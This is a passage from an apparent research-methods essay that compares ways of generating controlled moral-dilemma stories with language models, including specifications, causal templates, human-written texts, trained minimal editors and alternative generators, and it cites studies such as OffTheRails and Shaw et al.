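A more detailed instruction is the cheapest control. "Give the nurse a selfish motive and change nothing else" leaves a lot to the generator. A specification for the same rewrite could look like this:

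| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Change | She lies because she will earn a commission of 500 dollars if he accepts the treatment. She has no other motive. |
| Keep | She tells him that his insurance will pay in full. She knows that he will owe 10,000 dollars. She believes that he needs the treatment and expects him to refuse it if he knows the cost. |
| Severity | The lie is deliberate, and the text calls it a lie. |
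| Leave out | Debts, pressure from an employer, hesitation, guilt, later consequences and comments by the narrator. |
| If this is impossible | Return the word "failed" and no story. |

The last instruction gives the generator an alternative to writing a milder story, and it makes refusals easy to count.

Whoever writes the specification has to decide what the nurse believes about the treatment, which the short instruction left open. In the original story, she believes the patient needs it, and this is part of her motive. In the commission version, she could still believe this without acting on it, have no opinion, or think the treatment useless, which would make her conduct much worse. Keeping the belief changes the fewest facts, but some readers will then assume she is acting partly for the patient's sake.

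The specification still leaves choices to the generator. The generator can call the payment a commission, a bonus or a kickback, imply that the hospital permits or forbids such payments, and end on the money or on the patient's need. A researcher could reasonably settle these points for one story, though that would mean writing most of it. Doing so for a thousand stories would be too much work, so the instructions need general terms such as "a moderate selfish gain", and the generator has to decide what counts as moderate for a nurse, a landlord or an athlete.

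Researchers often leave such choices to the model on purpose. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, had a model raise the stakes of dilemmas while keeping the same setting and relationships. The prompt suggested complications such as conflicting loyalties, legal risks and time pressure, and the model worked out the details. In the nurse's case, a threatened lawsuit and a shortage of time would both raise the tension, but only the shortage of time would partly excuse her.

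An instruction to use a neutral tone can also conflict with an instruction to describe bad conduct plainly. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) asked for dilemmas in a "neutral, nonjudgmental tone". This discourages moral comment, but it could also lead a generator to replace "the nurse lied" with "the nurse gave an optimistic account", because "lied" isn't a neutral word. A specification that includes both instructions should state which has priority.

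### Templates with a fixed causal structure

A template reduces the generator's task from writing a story to filling gaps in one. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built theirs from *causal graphs*, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. Their benchmark, OffTheRails, varies three features:

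- The harm is either a means to a good outcome or a side effect of pursuing it.
- The harm either depends on what the main character does or would happen anyway.
- The main character either causes the harm or fails to prevent it.

These make eight versions of each scenario. GPT-4 supplied the character, the action, the harm, the good outcome and the other possible causes, and the researchers assembled these pieces into 400 texts from 50 scenarios. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which would improve its facilities but temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. In some versions, residents would lose the park anyway because the city has ordered construction.

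Reusing the same description of the harm prevents GPT-4 from softening it in one version but not in another. The comparison of means and side effects lacks this safeguard. GPT-4 often confused the two when it wrote both at once, so the researchers requested them separately and supervised this stage. The harm could therefore have been more severe in one structure than in the other.

As a check, 80 people rated the harms and benefits in ten scenarios, and their ratings showed no credible difference between the two structures. They rated the severe harms 1.42 points worse than the mild ones on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 could therefore make a harm clearly worse on request, but nobody compared its severe harms with ones written by people.

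In a second experiment, 100 people judged the mild versions of the same ten scenarios. Fränken and colleagues left out the severe versions because severe harm can overshadow other influences on a judgement. People found the conduct less permissible when the harm was avoidable (by 0.24 points) and when it was a means (by 0.09). The researchers also expected people to judge causing harm more harshly than failing to prevent it, as in earlier studies, but found no credible effect in that direction.

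The template may explain the weak result. When Noor causes the harm, she renovates the park herself, but when she fails to prevent it, a colleague does the renovating and Noor doesn't intervene. The comparison therefore varies another person's responsibility as well as whether Noor acts, and Fränken and colleagues mention the extra person as a possible explanation.

GPT-4's own choices could matter too. An order from the city makes the loss of the park inevitable, but unlike a flood, it also makes the loss official policy. The word "temporarily" makes the harm milder in every version. A template can prevent versions from being softened differently, but the generator can still make them all too mild.

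Lee and colleagues later wrote a long specification for GPT-5 that dealt with the extra person. It requires anyone who would act in one version of a scenario to be present and waiting in the other, so the friend stands beside the injured deer in both. This person can't be a boss or other superior, because a model might then answer "no" out of deference instead of reluctance to intervene.

GPT-5 returned only four structurally malformed results for 661 scenarios, so it could follow the format, but this doesn't show that the two versions in each pair were morally equivalent. GPT-5 still chose the most natural of several set-ups for each scenario and worded the outcomes. A generator can also pick up evaluative language from the researchers' examples, such as a sample pair in the prompt in which someone who repays a debt will "honor" a promise.

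Researchers can fix the range of topics in a similar way. Kilov and colleagues paired each of 50 combinations of moral themes with each of four social settings, and included about five stories for each pairing, for a total of 1,000. For each pairing, they preferred the stories with the highest dictionary scores for the intended theme. This gives clear examples of each theme, but probably favours stories that use explicit moral vocabulary.

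In the nurse example, people could write the sentences about what she knows and says, and the generator could supply only the motive. The generator could not then turn the lie into an exaggeration. It might also refuse less often because it would not write the deception itself, but this is untested. However, a thousand stories from a few templates sound alike, and respondents may notice which sentence keeps changing.

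### Text that people wrote

Researchers can avoid a generator's refusals and softening by using human-written material. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, which tests whether irrelevant experiences affect models' moral judgements. They collected 60 "moral distractors", 30 short texts and 30 images, from databases that psychologists use to study emotion. People had already rated how pleasant or unpleasant the material was. One text describes a pleasant picnic, another a foul smell.

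The researchers removed extreme events such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties. They also removed texts with a moral lesson, then changed the remaining ones from "I" to "you" by hand. They put each text before a moral scenario, with the word "Later" in between.

Even in clear-cut scenarios, adding an unpleasant text made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose the action that follows a moral rule, by an average of more than 30%. Most of this drop also occurred with neutral texts, since no model showed a difference of much more than 10% between the two kinds of text in these scenarios. Without the neutral texts, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of adding any story for an effect of unpleasantness.

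Reusing existing material also makes studies easier to compare. Kilov and colleagues reused the 30 texts and found that eight larger models still listed much the same moral features. The studies used different models and measured different things, but differences in the distractor texts can't explain the contrast, as they might have if each team had generated its own.

The ratings in the databases are about emotion, so the researchers themselves decided that the texts were morally irrelevant. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 4B treated a text about an untidy roommate as a sign that the person might be in a bad mood, and considered how this could affect their decision.

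Asking people to write the variations replaces the model's habits of emphasis with their own, because human writers also decide what readers will notice. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) calls this *pre-highlighting*. People who write moral test cases keep only the details that obviously matter and use words such as "steal" and "lie" that show what is at stake. The nurse's story, for example, has no names, ward or weather.

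The main drawback is the labour involved, because existing collections rarely contain the exact variation a study needs. One compromise is to have a model extend a set that people have already validated. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with a set of short descriptions of moral violations. The prompts defined the kind of violation, ruled out features that could confuse the comparison and listed everyday settings to cover. Experts then checked whether every new item was clear and fitted its category. Such a review doesn't establish that the new items are as severe as the old ones, so a study of severity would need new ratings.

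### An editor trained to change little

Researchers can also train a model to make smaller edits. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to suggest changes to online arguments that a user can accept or reject one by one. An edit counts as human-like if it passes three automatic checks:

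- The new sentence is close enough in meaning to the old one, according to a program that compares sentences numerically.
- The edit doesn't make the sentence less fluent.
- The pattern of kept, deleted, added and replaced words resembles the patterns in human edits.

Training rewards the model for the share of its edits that pass, $r_{\text{edit}}$, and for how appropriate the argument is after those edits, $r_{\text{arg}}$:

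$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{arg}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{edit}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the appropriateness score and the share of edits that pass. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5, an edited argument that scores 0.8 for appropriateness and has three of its four edits pass gets a reward of $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.775$.

The researchers tested the editor on 225 arguments that annotators had judged inappropriate. The last column shows how many of them a classifier accepted as appropriate after all the edits:

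| Model | Edits that pass all three checks | Arguments then classified as appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction only | 54% | 40% |
| Llama trained for appropriateness alone | 32% | 90% |
| Llama trained with the full reward | 67% | 42% |
| GPT-5, instruction only | 62% | 62% |

Training for appropriateness alone made the model rewrite heavily, and adding the three checks to the reward largely prevented this. With the full reward, the model passed only slightly more often than GPT-5 did with an instruction, even though it was trained on the checks. Human raters saw small improvements over the untrained Llama on a five-point scale. Similarity in meaning rose from 4.29 to 4.41 and fluency from 4.38 to 4.46, but only the gain in fluency was statistically significant.

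Small edits can still add up. Ziegenbein and colleagues applied the editor to its own output for 11 rounds. The average edit stayed close in meaning to the sentence it changed, but the whole argument's similarity to the original fell by 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People still ranked the last round's version first for overall quality in 82% of cases, so readers' preferences don't show whether the meaning has changed.

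This training itself has a normative aim, since an argument counts as inappropriate if it contains toxic emotions, shows too little commitment to the discussion or is hard to understand. Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that such a tool could be used for censorship or "tone policing". An editor trained this way might tone down a respondent's statement that the nurse robbed her patient, although the anger is part of what the study is meant to measure.

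For perturbations, the researcher would have to replace the appropriateness score with one for the target attribute, such as whether the nurse is motivated by her commission. Someone would then have to label examples of that motive, and the check on meaning might still accept "gave an optimistic account" as close enough to "lied". Other models can also influence the checks, since more than half of the training examples for the fluency check came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

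### A different generator

Changing the generator helps most with refusals, because refusal rates vary so much between models. But if a less safety-tuned model writes only the stories that the usual generator refused, the data will have a new bias. If the usual generator refuses mainly severe cases, the replacement will write a much larger share of the severe stories than of the mild ones, and any difference in style between the two models will look partly like an effect of severity. To measure that difference, the researcher can have the replacement also write a random sample of the stories that the usual generator completed.

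A less safety-tuned model also declines fewer of the requests it should decline. The researcher then has to decide which texts the model should not write, and has to read the results before respondents see them.

A more radical choice is a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. The researcher shows it several human-written pairs instead of an instruction, each with an original story and its altered version, then adds a new original for it to continue. The severity of its versions will depend partly on those examples. If the wrongdoers in them all have excuses, the nurse will probably have one too.

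Pretrained models can produce more varied text than instruction-tuned models. *EPSVec* (2026) compared real film reviews with generated ones. The tuned models' reviews had far fewer distinct openings than the real ones. A sentiment classifier trained on real reviews was also much more accurate on the tuned models' reviews than on real ones. This suggests that the tuned models wrote plainly positive or negative reviews, while people often mixed praise and criticism. If the same happens in moral stories, a tuned generator may avoid characters with mixed motives.

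More variety usually comes with less control over individual texts. *BARE* (2025) therefore has a pretrained model write drafts and a tuned model refine them. In its experiments, models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on data from either kind of model alone. For moral stories, however, the tuned model could soften a plain draft, so it may be safer to have people refine the drafts. *EPSVec* and *BARE* compare pretrained models with instruction-tuned models, so they don't isolate the effect of safety tuning.

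A model with less safety tuning can still have norms, because it learns from human writing during pretraining, and people rarely describe bad conduct without blaming or excusing someone. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories about bad experiences may often use them to justify immoral behaviour. If so, a pretrained model could add unpaid rent to the nurse's story because many stories about people who take money include such a reason.

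Pretraining data may also include text from tuned models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as a relatively clean example of a pretrained model, because newer ones such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on such text. A recent pretrained model may therefore have learned some habits of safety-tuned models without being safety-tuned itself.

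Tuning also affects models differently, as removing refusal behaviour did in Greco and colleagues' comparison. Shaw and colleagues found signs that instruction tuning made Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B more sensitive to the study's distractors, but other models did not show this pattern. A researcher who changes generators therefore has to test the new one as carefully as the old one.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* split the writing of 600 dilemmas among o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet to avoid bias, but using several generators only averages their biases. For example, if three generators soften the commission version by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points and each writes a third of the stories, the average softening is 1.0 point. The biases cancel only if some generators make the conduct look worse. A mixture is more informative if the researcher assigns stories to generators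 at random and records which model wrote each one.

### Matching the control to the problem

The choice depends on whether the main difficulty is unclear equivalence, refusal or moral shift. Some controls work well together. For example, people can write the sentence about the nurse's lie, a template can hold it fixed, and a specification can list the details the generator must leave out of the rest of the prompt.

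| Control | Unclear equivalence | Refusal | Moral shift | Whose norms remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Settles the cases its author foresaw | Can make refusals easier to count | Prohibits the additions it names | The researcher's, and the generator's wherever the text is silent |
| Template | Fixes the structure, though the structure may itself be unequal | May help if people write the sensitive sentences | Keeps shared sentences identical | The template designer's, and the generator's in the gaps |
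| Human-written or validated text | Helps only if people also judged equivalence | Avoids it | Avoids the generator's shifts | The writers' and raters' |
| Editor trained for small changes | Does not settle it | Not designed for it | Limits each edit, but not a series of edits | Those in the reward and the training data |
| Pretrained or less safety-tuned generator | Does not settle it | Usually reduces it | May reduce it or replace it with another | Those in the pretraining text and the examples |
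| Several generators | Does not settle it | Can fill some gaps | Averages it | Those the generators share |
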